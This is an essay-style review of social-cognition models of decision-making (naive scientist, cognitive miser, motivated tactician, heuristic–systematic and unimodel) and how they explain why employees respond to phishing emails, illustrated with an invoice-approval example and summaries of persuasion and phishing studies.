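# Cognitive miser and motivated tactician models of decision-making in explaining security behaviour

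## The three pictures of the thinker and the problem of the suspicious message

The cognitive miser and the motivated tactician are two models of human thinking from social cognition, the branch of social psychology that studies how people think about themselves and one another. In the cognitive miser model, people save mental effort by relying on shortcuts. In the motivated tactician model, people choose between shortcuts and careful thought according to their goals and situation. Both displaced an older model, the naive scientist, who weighs all the available evidence before judging. Security researchers have since borrowed the two newer models to explain why a person trusts one fraudulent message and questions another.

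### An invoice to approve by noon

Suppose an office worker opens an email at 11:20. It shows her company's logo, names the finance department as the sender, and asks her to follow a link and approve a supplier's invoice by noon. She approves several invoices a week, and this request may be genuine. She could check by reading the sender's full address, looking up the invoice in the accounts system or phoning a colleague in finance, but each check takes time and, on most days, would only confirm that the request is genuine.

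The email may also be phishing, a message that poses as legitimate to get a click, a password, data or money. McAlaney, Thackray and Taylor, in *The social psychology of cybersecurity*, point out that a sender can send tens of thousands of such emails at almost no cost, so the attack can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. If one recipient in a thousand responds, 20,000 emails produce twenty victims. An explanation of phishing therefore has to cover occasional lapses by people who judge nearly all of their mail correctly, as well as the behaviour of gullible people.

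The worker's inbox is full of cues, which are features of a message that a reader can use as signs, such as the sender's name, the logo or a misspelling. A heuristic is a simple rule that turns a cue into a judgement, such as "known senders can be trusted". Moskowitz (2005), in *Dual-Process Models*, describes how people learn these rules from experience and apply them when a cue brings them to mind. One of his examples is the rule that a widely shared opinion is probably correct, which lets a listener adopt the majority view without examining the arguments for it. Psychologists call this kind of judgement heuristic processing. The alternative is systematic processing, in which a person puts effort into examining the content of the message and the evidence for it.

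Systematic processing needs attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Other tasks compete for both, and the demand they make is called mental load. A worker who is also preparing for a one o'clock meeting has a higher mental load than one with an empty calendar.

### From the naive scientist to the cognitive miser

In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that ordinary people explain behaviour by looking for causes much as a scientist does, because knowing the causes of things enables them to act. The attribution theories that followed dominated social psychology in the 1970s. Bless and Greifeneder, in *What is social cognition research about?*, illustrate the idea with a student who has failed an exam. She considers how others did in the same exam, how she did in other exams and whether something unusual happened that day, and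 infers the cause from the pattern. A naive scientist at the office would treat the invoice email the same way, asking whether finance normally sends such requests by email, whether colleagues have received one and whether this supplier has billed the company before.

Attribution theories had replaced earlier theories in which people mainly try to keep their beliefs consistent. According to Hogg and Vaughan (2010), in *Social thinking*, those earlier theories lost support in the 1960s as it became clear that people tolerate considerable inconsistency. The naive scientist model lost support because, by the late 1970s, experiments were showing that people make errors a careful reasoner would not, even under ideal conditions.

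Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor, who made the next picture famous, ran some of those experiments. In *Social Cognition evolves* (2020), they recall a study in which observers watched the same conversation between two people from different seats. Observers believed that the person they were facing had influenced the conversation more. A scientist would have discounted the seat, because it is no evidence about who led the conversation. In another of their experiments, people listened to a group and later had to remember who had made which comment. They could recall that a woman had made a comment but not which woman, so they had linked the comment to the category and not to the individual. Over the same decade, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people estimate probabilities with quick rules of thumb that are sometimes badly wrong.

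Fiske and Taylor gathered this work into their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition* and modelled the thinker as a cognitive miser, someone who protects a limited capacity for thought by taking shortcuts. The phrase may be slightly older, since Hogg and Vaughan credit it to Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in 1980. The model left motivation out on purpose because, Fiske and Taylor explain, the field wanted to push purely cognitive explanations as far as they would go. On this view, people err because their capacity is limited, regardless of what they want.

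Bless and Greifeneder stress that the cognitive miser seeks accuracy just as the naive scientist does, but faster and with less effort, so "miser" does not mean "careless". They add that the miser's shortcuts often serve well in everyday life. For example, the office worker habitually trusts mail from finance. Finance does send her invoices, and the rule has probably been right hundreds of times.

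The miser also gives some objects more attention than others. Fiske and Taylor describe a default assumption that other people are moderately pleasant and reasonably capable. Someone who matches the default needs little thought. Someone who is unpleasant, or extreme in either direction, gives the observer new information and so gets more attention. Fiske tested this in her dissertation, published in 1980. Participants saw pairs of photographs showing sixteen people whose behaviour ranged from friendly to unfriendly and from civic-minded to irresponsible. She recorded how long participants looked at each person and calculated how much each piece of information affected their final impression. Both measures rose as the behaviour became more negative or more extreme.

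Fiske places the paper under "Cognitive misers" in a collection of her selected publications. The classification makes sense because looking time in her experiment changed with what was on the screen, while the participants' goals stayed the same throughout. Without that distinction, the result could be taken for early evidence of the motivated tactician, since people were spending effort selectively.

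That limit matters a great deal for phishing. The miser's longer look depends on a departure from the ordinary, and a competent fraudster takes care to write an ordinary email. A message that threatens the worker with arrest stands out. A polite request to approve an invoice, with the right logo, sits close to her moderately positive default and gives her no reason to slow down. (The step from photographs of people to emails is an extrapolation, and Fiske's experiment does not test it.)

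### The motivated tactician and the Continuum Model

Fiske and Taylor list three patterns in the findings that accumulated towards the end of the twentieth century and weakened the cognitive miser model. People used strategies that were good enough for everyday purposes, and were not as helplessly prone to error as the model suggested. They also went beyond the information in front of them, using traits, stereotypes and stories to build meaning. Finally, how hard they thought depended on their goals. This third pattern did the most damage, because a model without goals cannot explain it. Fiske and Taylor describe the miser as "a bit bloodless, lacking motivation and context".

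Fiske also had two findings to reconcile. In the "who said what" experiment, people sorted others into categories at once, whereas in her dissertation they built an impression piece by piece. Both results were sound, so the useful question became when people do each.

The motivated tactician got its name in the 1991 edition of the textbook. Hogg and Vaughan quote its definition, in which the tactician has several strategies available and "chooses among them based on goals, motives, and needs". Under this definition, she sometimes chooses wisely and sometimes defensively, for the sake of speed or self-esteem. She differs from the naive scientist because she can choose badly and can think hard to support a conclusion she already likes. Moskowitz likewise notes that people can work hard to uphold a bias.

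Fiske and Steven Neuberg developed the idea in detail in their 1990 Continuum Model, which describes how one person forms an impression of another. It was one of several such theories. Marilynn Brewer had published a comparable model two years earlier and coined the term "dual-process model" for it.

In the Continuum Model, the perceiver first sorts the other person into a category based on whatever stands out, typically gender, race or age. Moskowitz quotes Fiske and Neuberg, who say that the category tends to come from features that the perceiver notices first, or that are physically visible, unusual in the setting, already active in memory or related to the perceiver's mood. The perceiver then checks whether the category fits the person well enough for the purpose at hand, and stops there if it does. Fiske and Taylor give the example of a shop cashier, about whom most customers never need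 to know more than the person's job.

The perceiver attends more closely when the person fits the category poorly, for example when the cashier's gender is ambiguous, or when the perceiver has a reason to care, for example when the cashier turns out to be the friend of a friend. With more attention, the impression can move along a continuum, which gives the model its name, away from the category and towards the person's individual attributes.

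For an email, the category might be "invoice request from finance", which the worker infers from the sender's name and the logo. If nothing seems wrong and little is at stake, she approves the request. If the supplier's name is strange, the email fits the category poorly and she looks at it again. She may also carefully check an email that fits the category perfectly, because she has her own reason for wanting to be right. The Continuum Model can account for this last case, which the cognitive miser model cannot.

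The evidence that motives have this effect comes from research on people who depend on one another. Fiske and Taylor report that people think harder about a person they need. They also report that subordinates study their bosses, while bosses, who control the resources and have many subordinates to keep track of, rely more on stereotypes. Fiske and Taylor acknowledge that most of these examples come from their own laboratories and that other people's work would have served as well or better. Hogg and Vaughan's textbook gives the same order of events, however, and cites a 1985 review in which Carolin Showers and Nancy Cantor had already noted the return of motivation.

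This research doesn't carry over directly to phishing, because thinking harder about what a person is like or wants is different from asking whether they are who they claim to be. An office worker who is anxious to please the finance department might study the request closely, get every detail of the approval right and never look at the sender's address. Her goal affects what she looks at as well as how closely she looks, so an account of phishing based only on "high motivation" will be incomplete.

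### Where the three factors come from

Phishing research has also used the motivated tactician model, in a much shorter form. McAlaney and Hills (2020), in *Understanding Phishing Email Processing and Perceived Trustworthiness Through Eye Tracking*, state that the urgency, perceived importance and complexity of a situation partly determine whether a person acts as a cognitive miser or as a naive scientist. They add that social engineers, who gain access to systems by manipulating users, try to influence which of the two a person acts as. A threat or a deadline in an email is meant to prompt the cognitive miser's quick decision.

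McAlaney and Hills credit the claim to Arie Kruglanski, citing his 1996 chapter "Motivated social cognition: principles of the interface" in the handbook *Social psychology*, but they give no page number or quotation. It is safest to treat the three factors as McAlaney and Hills's summary of the tactician literature unless a passage in Kruglanski's chapter is found to support the list.

Other statements of the model give different lists, so this one calls for caution. The 1991 definition names goals, motives and needs. Bless and Greifeneder say that people simplify especially under time pressure or in unusually complex situations, which covers two of the three factors but omits importance. Moskowitz starts from Jerome Bruner's 1957 remark that a "close look" usually demands too much under conditions of speed, risk and limited capacity. He then names three sources of the difficulty: many simultaneous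 tasks, deadlines and tasks that are hard in themselves.

Comparing the three-factor list with these shows that it mixes two kinds of influence. A deadline or a difficult task limits how much a person can think, while importance gives her a reason to think. A worker may have good reason to think but no time, or have time but no interest, so a theory has to separate the two kinds of influence to predict what she will do.

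"Urgency" also has several meanings here. In a phishing email it usually means an urgency cue, which is wording that demands fast action. This differs from time pressure, a real limit on how long the reader has to decide. The worker's email says noon, but there may be no consequence if she approves the invoice at two. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) describe the need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, and use "urgency" to mean a person's inclination to reach closure as soon as possible. The reader's inclination varies with the person and the situation, and can be strong even when an email sets no deadline. A study that cites Kruglanski for urgency and then manipulates the wording of a message is testing a different concept, unless it also shows that the wording made readers want to be done with the matter.

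The list also leaves out how the three factors combine. In the invoice email, the noon deadline favours a shortcut and the money at stake favours a check, and we cannot tell from the claim which should matter more. For complexity, even the direction of the effect is unclear. If the invoice covers four suppliers and two currencies, the worker may rely on the sender's name because working it all out is too much trouble. Under the Continuum Model, she may equally well slow down, because the email no longer fits her idea of a routine request.

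### What each picture predicts

The differences are clearest when the email stays the same and only the worker's situation changes. In the table below, she receives the same message on three different days, and nothing in it looks odd.

| Picture | An ordinary morning | Ten minutes to noon, with other work waiting | A morning when she knows that auditors will review her approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
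| Naive scientist | Checks the address, the invoice record and the sender | Checks them all, and misses noon if she has to | Checks them all |
| Cognitive miser | Approves on the strength of the sender's name | Approves, after an even shorter look | Approves on the strength of the sender's name |
| Motivated tactician | Probably approves, since the email fits and little hangs on it | Probably approves, since she has little room to do otherwise | Probably checks, since she now has a reason to want to be right |

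The naive scientist model describes routine work poorly. Few people who approve several invoices a week investigate each one as if it were new, and an office where they did would get little else done. The cognitive miser model describes both routine work and work under pressure much better, and people who fall for an attack usually have taken a shortcut. This is presumably why the model appeals to those who have to explain a successful attack.

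The claim that people are misers is not a sufficient explanation on its own, because it fits whether the worker approves a fraudulent invoice or catches the fraud. If she catches it, the claim's defender can say that something about the email must have struck her as odd. The model does help predict when she will check. She should look longer at a message that is negative or extreme, and less carefully when her capacity is short. But a well-made phishing email is neither negative nor extreme, and capacity cannot explain why she lets an email through unchecked on one free morning but examines the same email on another free morning when the auditors are due. Only her purpose has changed, and the miser model does not account for purpose.

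A security team that believes people are simply cognitive misers can make fraudulent emails look odder, perhaps with a warning banner, or reduce the load on staff. Under the motivated tactician model, the team could also change the consequences of a hasty approval for the person who gives it, though experiments would need to test whether that works. McAlaney and Hills noted in 2020 that research connecting the features of phishing emails to the way readers process them was lacking, and their own small eye-tracking study left it unclear whether such features cause miserly reading at all.

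The motivated tactician model can also become untestable. "It depends on her goals" can explain any outcome if the researcher infers the worker's goals from what she did, taking a click as evidence that she did not care and a phone call to finance as evidence that she did. To make a prediction, the researcher has to set or measure her goals before she opens the email, and also specify how much checking will satisfy her. The heuristic–systematic model, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) review, includes a rule for how much checking is enough. People prefer less effort, but will do extra work to reach the level of confidence they want, known as their sufficiency threshold.

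## The rule for how much a person will think

The sufficiency threshold is the central idea of the heuristic–systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken began in her doctoral dissertation and published in 1980. Her model includes a rule for choosing between strategies, which the 1991 definition of the motivated tactician lacks. She built it to explain persuasion, or how people change their opinions after reading or hearing a message. Researchers have since applied it to jury decisions, negotiation, product warnings and phishing.

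Chaiken and Ledgerwood trace the idea partly to an experiment by Shelley Taylor, who later co-wrote *Social Cognition*. Taylor showed women photographs of three men and gave some of the women false readings of their own bodily reactions, which suggested that they strongly preferred one man. Women who expected no further contact rated the men's attractiveness in line with the false readings, but those who expected to meet one of the men within a few weeks did not. The women who expected a meeting also looked at the pictures for longer and made more critical comments, which suggests that they were thinking harder. Chaiken wondered whether the prospect of consequences would similarly change how people read a persuasive message.

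### Two modes and two principles

In the heuristic mode, a person uses a rule only if a cue brings it to mind and they regard it as a reliable guide to the judgement at hand. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a voter who likes Greenpeace and the National Basketball Association equally but finds only Greenpeace's endorsement reassuring on an environmental question. Likewise, an office worker who has just read about forged sender names will remember the rule "known senders can be trusted" but may no longer rely on it. People can apply such rules on purpose or without noticing.

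The systematic mode requires more of the reader, who must want to think carefully and have the time, attention and some knowledge of the subject to do so. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) describes an experiment by Baron and colleagues that separates motivation from ability. Participants made judgements after learning what other people had answered. Highly motivated participants relied on what they saw, but went along with the others when the experimenters showed the material too briefly for anyone to identify the right answer. Moderately motivated participants went along with the others whether or not they could have worked out the answer themselves.

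Two principles determine which mode a person uses and for how long. The preference for less effort is the least effort principle, and the willingness to do extra work to reach the sufficiency threshold is the sufficiency principle. Together they give a rule based on one quantity:

*confidence gap = desired confidence − actual confidence*

The sufficiency threshold is the confidence a reader wants to have in her judgment. She tries cues first because they take little effort, and she stops if they bring her confidence up to the threshold. If they don't, or if the message offers no usable cues, she turns to systematic processing and continues until she reaches the threshold or runs out of capacity.

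### The invoice email in numbers

Suppose we measure the office worker's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, using invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. On an ordinary morning she wants to be at 60 before she settles on a judgement, and the company logo has already raised her confidence to 55, leaving a gap of 5. One more cue, such as the finance department's usual sign-off, adds 10 points, so she approves the invoice.

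On the morning when auditors will review her approvals, she wants to be at 85. The same email now leaves her 30 points short, and the sign-off still adds only 10. She has no easy cues left to make up the other 20, so she reads the sender's full address and looks up the invoice in the accounts system.

If the email carries the name of a colleague she has dealt with for years, her actual confidence rises to 90. That is above even the higher threshold, so she stops checking, although the auditors are still coming and she still cares about being right. The prediction that a motivated tactician will probably check when something is at stake therefore holds only if she also feels unsure. A fraudster who can't lower her standards can still easily raise her confidence by copying a name.

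Capacity can also end the process. Suppose the familiar name is absent, each minute of checking adds 4 points, and she has three minutes before a meeting. She gets from 65 to 77 and has to stop 8 points short. The rule explains why she stops but doesn't determine whether she then approves the invoice, rejects it or leaves it until the afternoon. Predicting that requires a further assumption.

Confidence here means confidence in whatever judgement she is about to make, which may be that the email is fraudulent. A misspelt company name could take her confidence that it is fraudulent straight to 90, and she would then delete the email without reading the rest. Heuristic processing lets some phishing emails through, but it also catches others.

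A person can have a gap of 30 because she wants a lot of confidence or because she has very little, and we can't tell which from how much she reads. Wood lists factors that made people in experiments process messages more systematically, including unexpected framing, personal relevance and mixed feelings about the topic. She writes that these work "presumably" by lowering actual confidence or raising desired confidence. Her caution is justified, because inferring the gap from the effort is as circular as inferring the worker's goals from her click.

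Wood also reports that people process more systematically when careful thought is likely to make them more confident, for example when they believe they can evaluate a message or when its language is easy to follow. So a large gap in confidence may not be enough to make someone think carefully. If the worker cannot tell a genuine web address from a forged one, studying the address will not help her, and she may phone finance or fall back on the sender's name. To predict which check she will make, we would need to know how much confidence she lacks and how much she expects each check to give her.

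### Chaiken's 1980 experiment

Chaiken and her colleagues added the confidence-gap formula after the first test of the model. For that test, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) recruited 207 students at the University of Massachusetts. She excluded nine who were suspicious of the experiment and fifteen who missed the follow-up or connected it with the laboratory session, leaving 183.

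Each student was told that the study had two sessions and that in the second, which never took place, they would discuss an assigned topic, either sleep habits or a change from two university terms to three. The students then read an interview with a university administrator, who was made likable by praising undergraduates as responsible and mature or unlikable by calling them irresponsible and immature. He gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to three terms. Half of the students read about the topic they expected to discuss, so their opinion had consequences, and the other half read about the other topic.

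Chaiken measured agreement on a 15-point scale and calculated how far each student's opinion had moved from the average opinion of students who had read about the other topic. The table gives the mean change in each condition.

| Consequences and speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| High consequences, likable speaker | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| High consequences, unlikable speaker | 3.28 | 0.48 |
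| Low consequences, likable speaker | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Low consequences, unlikable speaker | 1.41 | 0.95 |

When the consequences were high, students' opinions moved by about 3.0 points after six arguments and 1.3 after two, and the speaker's likability made no significant difference. When the consequences were low, their opinions moved by 2.59 points for the likable speaker and 1.18 for the unlikable one, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

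Other measures indicated that the high-consequences group had read more carefully. These students spent longer on the transcript, as timed secretly by an experimenter, and recalled more arguments, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.98 in the low-consequences group. Their opinion change correlated with how many arguments they recalled and how favourable their thoughts about the message were, but these correlations were weak in the low-consequences group.

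About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students, pretending to run a campus survey, and asked for their opinions. The high-consequences group had largely kept its new opinions. Among low-consequences students who had read the likable speaker, the average opinion change had dropped from 2.59 to 1.65.

This pattern fits the model well, but the statistics are weaker than the summary suggests. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not show that the two groups differ. Chaiken also had to test whether consequences changed the effects of arguments and likability, and those tests gave p-values of .24 and .25, far above the conventional cutoff of .05. She reports these results, but her later summary with Ledgerwood leaves them out.

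In the table, nearly all the effect of extra arguments in the high-consequences group comes from students who read the unlikable speaker. With the likable speaker, four more arguments added only about 0.6 points. A pleasant source may have reassured even motivated readers, as the familiar name does in the invoice example, but the test for this three-way pattern also missed the cutoff.

It's also unclear which shortcut the students used. They rated the likable speaker as more expert, sincere and trustworthy, as well as more likable, and among low-consequences students his perceived expertise predicted opinion change better than his attractiveness did. They may have relied on "experts are right" rather than "I agree with people I like".

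Chaiken's second experiment gave firmer support. She asked 80 students at the University of Toronto to read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. The arguments favoured a three-term system that would begin in 1981 or in 1985. Among students who thought the change was years away, the likable speaker was more persuasive, shifting opinions by a mean of 4.68 points against 2.18 for the unlikable speaker. Among those who thought it was imminent, the order reversed, with 2.78 points for the likable speaker and 3.73 for the unlikable one. The second difference was not significant by itself, but this time the test of whether the groups differed was significant. Both experiments measured agreement with an opinion, and neither asked students to decide whether the speaker was who he claimed to be.

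### How the two modes combine

In Chaiken's model, a person who starts to think systematically can still use shortcuts, and the two modes can combine in three ways.

When the cue and careful thought lead to the same conclusion, their effects can add up. If the worker finds that the address is right and the invoice matches the records, the familiar name can still make her a little more confident than those checks alone would. When the conclusions conflict, careful thought can weaken the cue's effect. If the address turns out to belong to an unknown company, the logo will have little influence on her judgement. According to a review by Chaiken and colleagues, most experiments up to 1989 had found this weakening effect.

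The cue can also bias careful thought. Suppose the invoice gives new bank details for the supplier, which could mean a routine change or a theft. A worker who trusts the sender may study the details at length and still conclude that the supplier has changed banks. Chaiken and Maheswaran found such a bias in 1994 when motivated readers faced ambiguous arguments.

Darke and colleagues found that people think more about an issue that affects them even when they have no arguments to read. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe how these researchers told college students that 80 per cent of their peers supported, or opposed, compulsory final examinations, according to a poll of either ten students or a thousand. Some participants believed that the examinations would begin the next year and affect them, and others that they would begin in ten years. Those who expected to be affected thought of reasons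 that leaned towards the majority view, and these reasons shaped their attitudes. But these students gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others followed the majority whatever the size of the poll.

In this experiment, more thought made people better at judging how reliable a cue was and also led them to produce reasons for agreeing with it. The time a person spends on a phishing email is therefore an imperfect sign of how well she has protected herself, because she may have spent it questioning the sender or explaining away the oddities in a message she already believed.

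### What a person wants to be confident about

Chaiken first assumed that readers want an accurate judgement. She and her colleagues later added two other motives. Defence motivation is the desire to protect a belief, an interest or a view of oneself. Impression motivation is the desire to hold opinions that other people will find acceptable. Either can lead to shortcuts or to careful thought, so the rule for effort stays the same, but the threshold changes meaning. For a defensive reader, it is how confident she wants to be that her judgement protects what she values. For a reader with an impression motive, it is how confident she wants to be that other people will find her judgement acceptable.

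In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, students expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should announce election results while people were still voting. They knew the partner's opinion. Before the discussion, they read stories that prompted them to think about either finding the truth or getting along with others, and then read a balanced essay on the issue. Both groups listed the same number of relevant thoughts, but the group prompted to think about getting along listed thoughts that favoured the partner's side and reported attitudes much closer to the partner's.

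Wood describes a related study in which Lundgren and Prislin let participants choose what to read. Participants who wanted to be accurate chose arguments on both sides. Those who wanted to make a good impression chose arguments that agreed with their partner, and those who wanted to defend their own position chose arguments that supported it. The opinions participants formed to please a partner persisted when they later answered in private, so they were not just being polite.

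The office worker anxious to please finance has an impression motive of this kind. A worker who approved a payment to the same supplier last week wants to believe the supplier is genuine, because otherwise she has already made an expensive mistake. Telling either of them to "think carefully" could make them think more, but in the wrong direction. None of these experiments used fraudulent messages, so how strongly such motives affect responses to phishing is an open question.

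Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken provide evidence linking motives to the confidence gap. They showed students a poll on a campus issue in which the students had a personal interest. The students thought more about the arguments when the poll went against their interest, apparently because it had reduced their confidence. When it supported their interest, they adopted the opinion that suited them with little thought. An email promising a refund to someone expecting one may close the gap in the same way.

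### The elaboration likelihood model

At about the same time, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a similar theory, the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration means thinking about the information relevant to an issue. Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, call persuasion through careful thought the central route and persuasion with little thought the peripheral route. As in Chaiken's model, people think carefully only when they have both the motivation and the ability.

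Petty has written that the central and peripheral routes operate together at most points between no thought and full thought, and that the central route gains influence as the peripheral route loses it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood therefore overstate the difference between these routes and their own two modes when they describe the routes as mutually exclusive. Chaiken's model has no trade-off between its modes, so a cue can keep its full effect while the reader is thinking hard.

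Petty and Cacioppo also emphasise that the same feature of a message can influence readers in different ways. The sender name "IT department" might persuade an inattentive reader directly. A reader who is unsure whether the email deserves her attention might use the name to decide how closely to read, and a careful reader might treat it as evidence, asking whether IT would send such a request. For this report's question, Chaiken's model has the advantage of an explicit rule for when a person stops thinking.

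### One process or two?

Arie Kruglanski, whom McAlaney and Hills cite for their three factors, disputes that there are two modes. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a "unimodel" in which cues and arguments are both evidence. They differ in content, but people reason from each in the same way, by applying a rule to a fact. One reader believes that experts are right, learns that the speaker is an expert, and infers that the speaker is right. Another believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, learns that a chemical damages it, and infers that the chemical should be banned.

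Many experiments had found that motivation increases the effect of arguments and reduces that of cues. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that this happened because researchers had made the cues easier to process. They examined thirteen influential studies from both research traditions. In all of them the cue seemed easier to process, and in most it came first. For example, a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman put a short statement about the source's expertise before eight developed arguments. Unmotivated readers might have used the cues only because they were easy and came early. The objection applies less fully to Chaiken's 1980 experiment, where, as Kruglanski and Thompson note, the information about the speaker was roughly as long as the arguments.

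They then ran four studies at the University of Maryland that varied these features. In the first, students read a full-page résumé of an educator, followed by his letter in favour of compulsory final examinations. The résumé presented him as an expert on either university curricula or physical education for young children. Students who thought the policy could affect them favoured it more when he was an expert on curricula, with mean attitudes of 0.22 against −0.95 on a scale from −4 to 4. Among students at no risk of taking the examinations, his expertise made no reliable difference. Earlier studies had usually found the reverse, that expertise mattered most to people with little at stake.

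In the second study, all the students believed that the policy might affect them, but half had the added mental load of remembering a nine-digit number as they read. The educator's expertise influenced only those without the number. In the third study, some students read a summary of about 50 words instead of the long résumé. Remembering the number again removed the effect of expertise for students who read the résumé, but not for those who read the summary.

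The fourth study used only arguments. Students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and the researchers made each set either strong or weak. The strength of the short arguments affected only the attitudes of students with little at stake (means of 2.20 for strong arguments and 0.93 for weak ones), while the strength of the long arguments affected only those of students with much at stake (1.94 and 0.33). The short arguments therefore had the same effect as cues in the older experiments.

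The article drew fifteen commentaries, including one from Chaiken and colleagues and one from Petty and colleagues. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) answered the commentaries together in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. *The Heuristic-Systematic Model of Social Information Processing*, an unsigned chapter excerpt that the blogger spkggul posted in 2022, replies that the objection wrongly ties each mode to one kind of information, because people can also examine a cue closely or skim an argument. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's definition supports this reply, since it counts careful thought about the person arguing as systematic processing. By that definition, a student who works through a one-page résumé is processing it systematically, so the Maryland results are unsurprising.

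I find this reply convincing as a defence of the theory, but if either kind of information can receive either kind of processing, calling something a "cue" no longer predicts who will use it. Kruglanski and Thompson also point out that researchers had not followed the broad definition. Chaiken and Maheswaran, for instance, counted only thoughts about the product's features in their index of systematic processing, which left out careful thought about the source.

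The wider dispute over dual-process theories continues. In *How research on persuasion can inform dual-process models of judgment*, Petty, Wegener and Briñol (2023) replied to a later critic, Wim De Neys, that the persuasion models had often avoided the faults he found in other dual-process theories.

A model of phishing can include the confidence gap on either view, because Kruglanski and Thompson also hold that thinking begins with a gap between a person's actual and desired knowledge and ends when that gap closes. The choice of view affects how the modeller describes the email. If she sorts its features into cues and content, and assumes that motivation shifts attention from cues to content, she will treat all information about the sender alike. But the display name takes a moment to read, while the technical record of the servers that handled the email takes effort and some expertise.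 The message itself also varies in difficulty, since a four-page contract takes more effort to read than "please approve by noon."

A modeller following the unimodel would record how hard each piece of information is to process, where it comes in the sequence and how relevant the reader thinks it is. Readers should then use the difficult pieces more when they have more motivation and spare capacity, whether those pieces concern the sender or the request. An experiment could test this by presenting the same evidence of forgery in easy and difficult forms, both in the sender's details and in the body of the email. If difficulty predicts who notices the forgery equally well in both places, the modeller can drop the distinction between cues and content.

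## Measuring how carefully a message was read

To test predictions like these, a researcher has to know how carefully each person read the email. The easiest record to get is a log of who clicked, but it is circular to infer careless reading from a click on a phishing link and then explain the click by the careless reading. Inferring the reader's goals from the click would be circular in the same way.

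The inference can fail in both directions. The office worker may study the invoice for five minutes, persuade herself that the supplier has changed banks, and click. A colleague who doesn't click may never have opened the email. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the logs of a research university that sent its staff and faculty 192,840 simulated phishing emails over 17 campaigns. In the campaigns that tracked opening, recipients opened only 35 per cent of the emails, so most of the people who avoided the link had probably not read the message at all. (Tracking usually depends on the mail program loading an image, so the true figure may be higher.)

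Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* mentions an experiment that began with a genuine informational email, in which only four in ten recipients clicked the link. Someone who ignores most links will also ignore most fraudulent ones, without judging whether they are genuine.

### Questionnaires and thinking aloud

Researchers therefore have to measure careful reading by something other than the response, and most ask people how they read. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, reviewed 17 studies of how people process fraudulent messages and found that the studies relied mainly on questionnaires after the event. On one widely used five-point scale, agreeing with "I skimmed (i.e., moved quickly) through the Facebook message" counts as heuristic processing, while agreeing that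 one thought about what to do based on the message counts as systematic processing.

Questionnaires are cheap and are as easy to use after a real attack as after a laboratory task. But a worker who dealt with forty emails that morning may not remember how she read one of them. If she has already learned that it was fake, she may infer from her click that she skimmed it, the same mistake a researcher can make. Asking her before telling her the email was fake reduces this problem. The wording can also mislead. The same scale counts "I briefly looked at the sender/source of the message" as heuristic, although a brief look at the full address may be all an experienced reader needs to catch a forgery.

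Some questionnaires are also weak measures. *Phishing Susceptibility* (2012) surveyed 321 people at a university about an email headed "UPGRADE YOUR EMAIL ACCOUNT NOW". It lists its single-question measures and its measure of cognitive effort among its limitations. In a hospital phishing simulation, Yeng et al. (2026) found low internal consistency in several of their psychological scales, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same thing did not agree well.

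Other researchers have measured the by-products of thought. Shang and colleagues describe a study that counted the words people wrote when explaining their response and tested which parts of the email they could recall. These measures depend less on people's insight into their own thinking, but they also reflect how talkative people are and how good their memories are. Paying more attention doesn't always help people detect deception. In a study of deceptive shopping websites, people who detected the deception had paid no more attention to the telltale cues than people who missed it.

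In a think-aloud study, the participant says what she is thinking as she reads, so she gives her reasons before she knows the outcome. The researcher can tell a reader who is questioning new bank details in a message from one who is making excuses for them. However, having to explain themselves to an observer gives people a reason to think harder, so the method may produce the careful reading it is supposed to detect. It is better for learning what careful readers think about than for measuring how often people read carefully.

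### Reading time, gaze and checks

Software can record how long an email stays open without disturbing the reader, but the time is hard to interpret. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, cite an eye-tracking experiment by Pfeffel and colleagues in which people who detected phishing looked longer at the header, where the sender's details are, but spent less time on the emails overall. A short reading time can therefore mean neglect or skill, and a long one may only mean that the reader was interrupted. Comparing each person's time with their own time on genuine emails of similar length accounts for differences in reading speed, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

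Eye tracking also records where the reader looked, so a researcher can see that someone never looked at the sender's address. It doesn't show whether someone who did look compared the address with the one they expected. The equipment can also fail, and Zhuo and colleagues lost the gaze data of 37 of their 115 participants.

The checks a reader makes, such as phoning finance, relate more closely to the sufficiency principle, because she would make the extra effort only if she still felt unsure. Logs don't record phone calls or anything she can see without clicking, so a low count of checks is weaker evidence of careless reading than a high count is of careful reading.

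Researchers also have to decide beforehand which actions count as checks. Zhuo and colleagues observed that participants rarely looked at the web address that appears when the pointer rests on a link. Instead, they opened the link and looked at the address in the browser, a check that an ordinary phishing log would record as a failure.

### Judging, clicking and reporting

Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. In the university logs, recipients clicked the link in 12.47 per cent of the emails and reported 5.62 per cent as suspicious. When a campaign asked for login details, recipients submitted them in response to 2.99 per cent of the emails. An employee can click the link and then report the same email, so Hydari and colleagues count an email as handled safely only if the employee reported it without clicking.

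Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22 per cent clicked and 16.81 per cent reported the email. At least 76 per cent therefore did neither, and we cannot determine from these rates how many of them recognised the fraud. People may also stay silent after being deceived. In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) deceived people in their usual surroundings, and those who fell for the email told no one.

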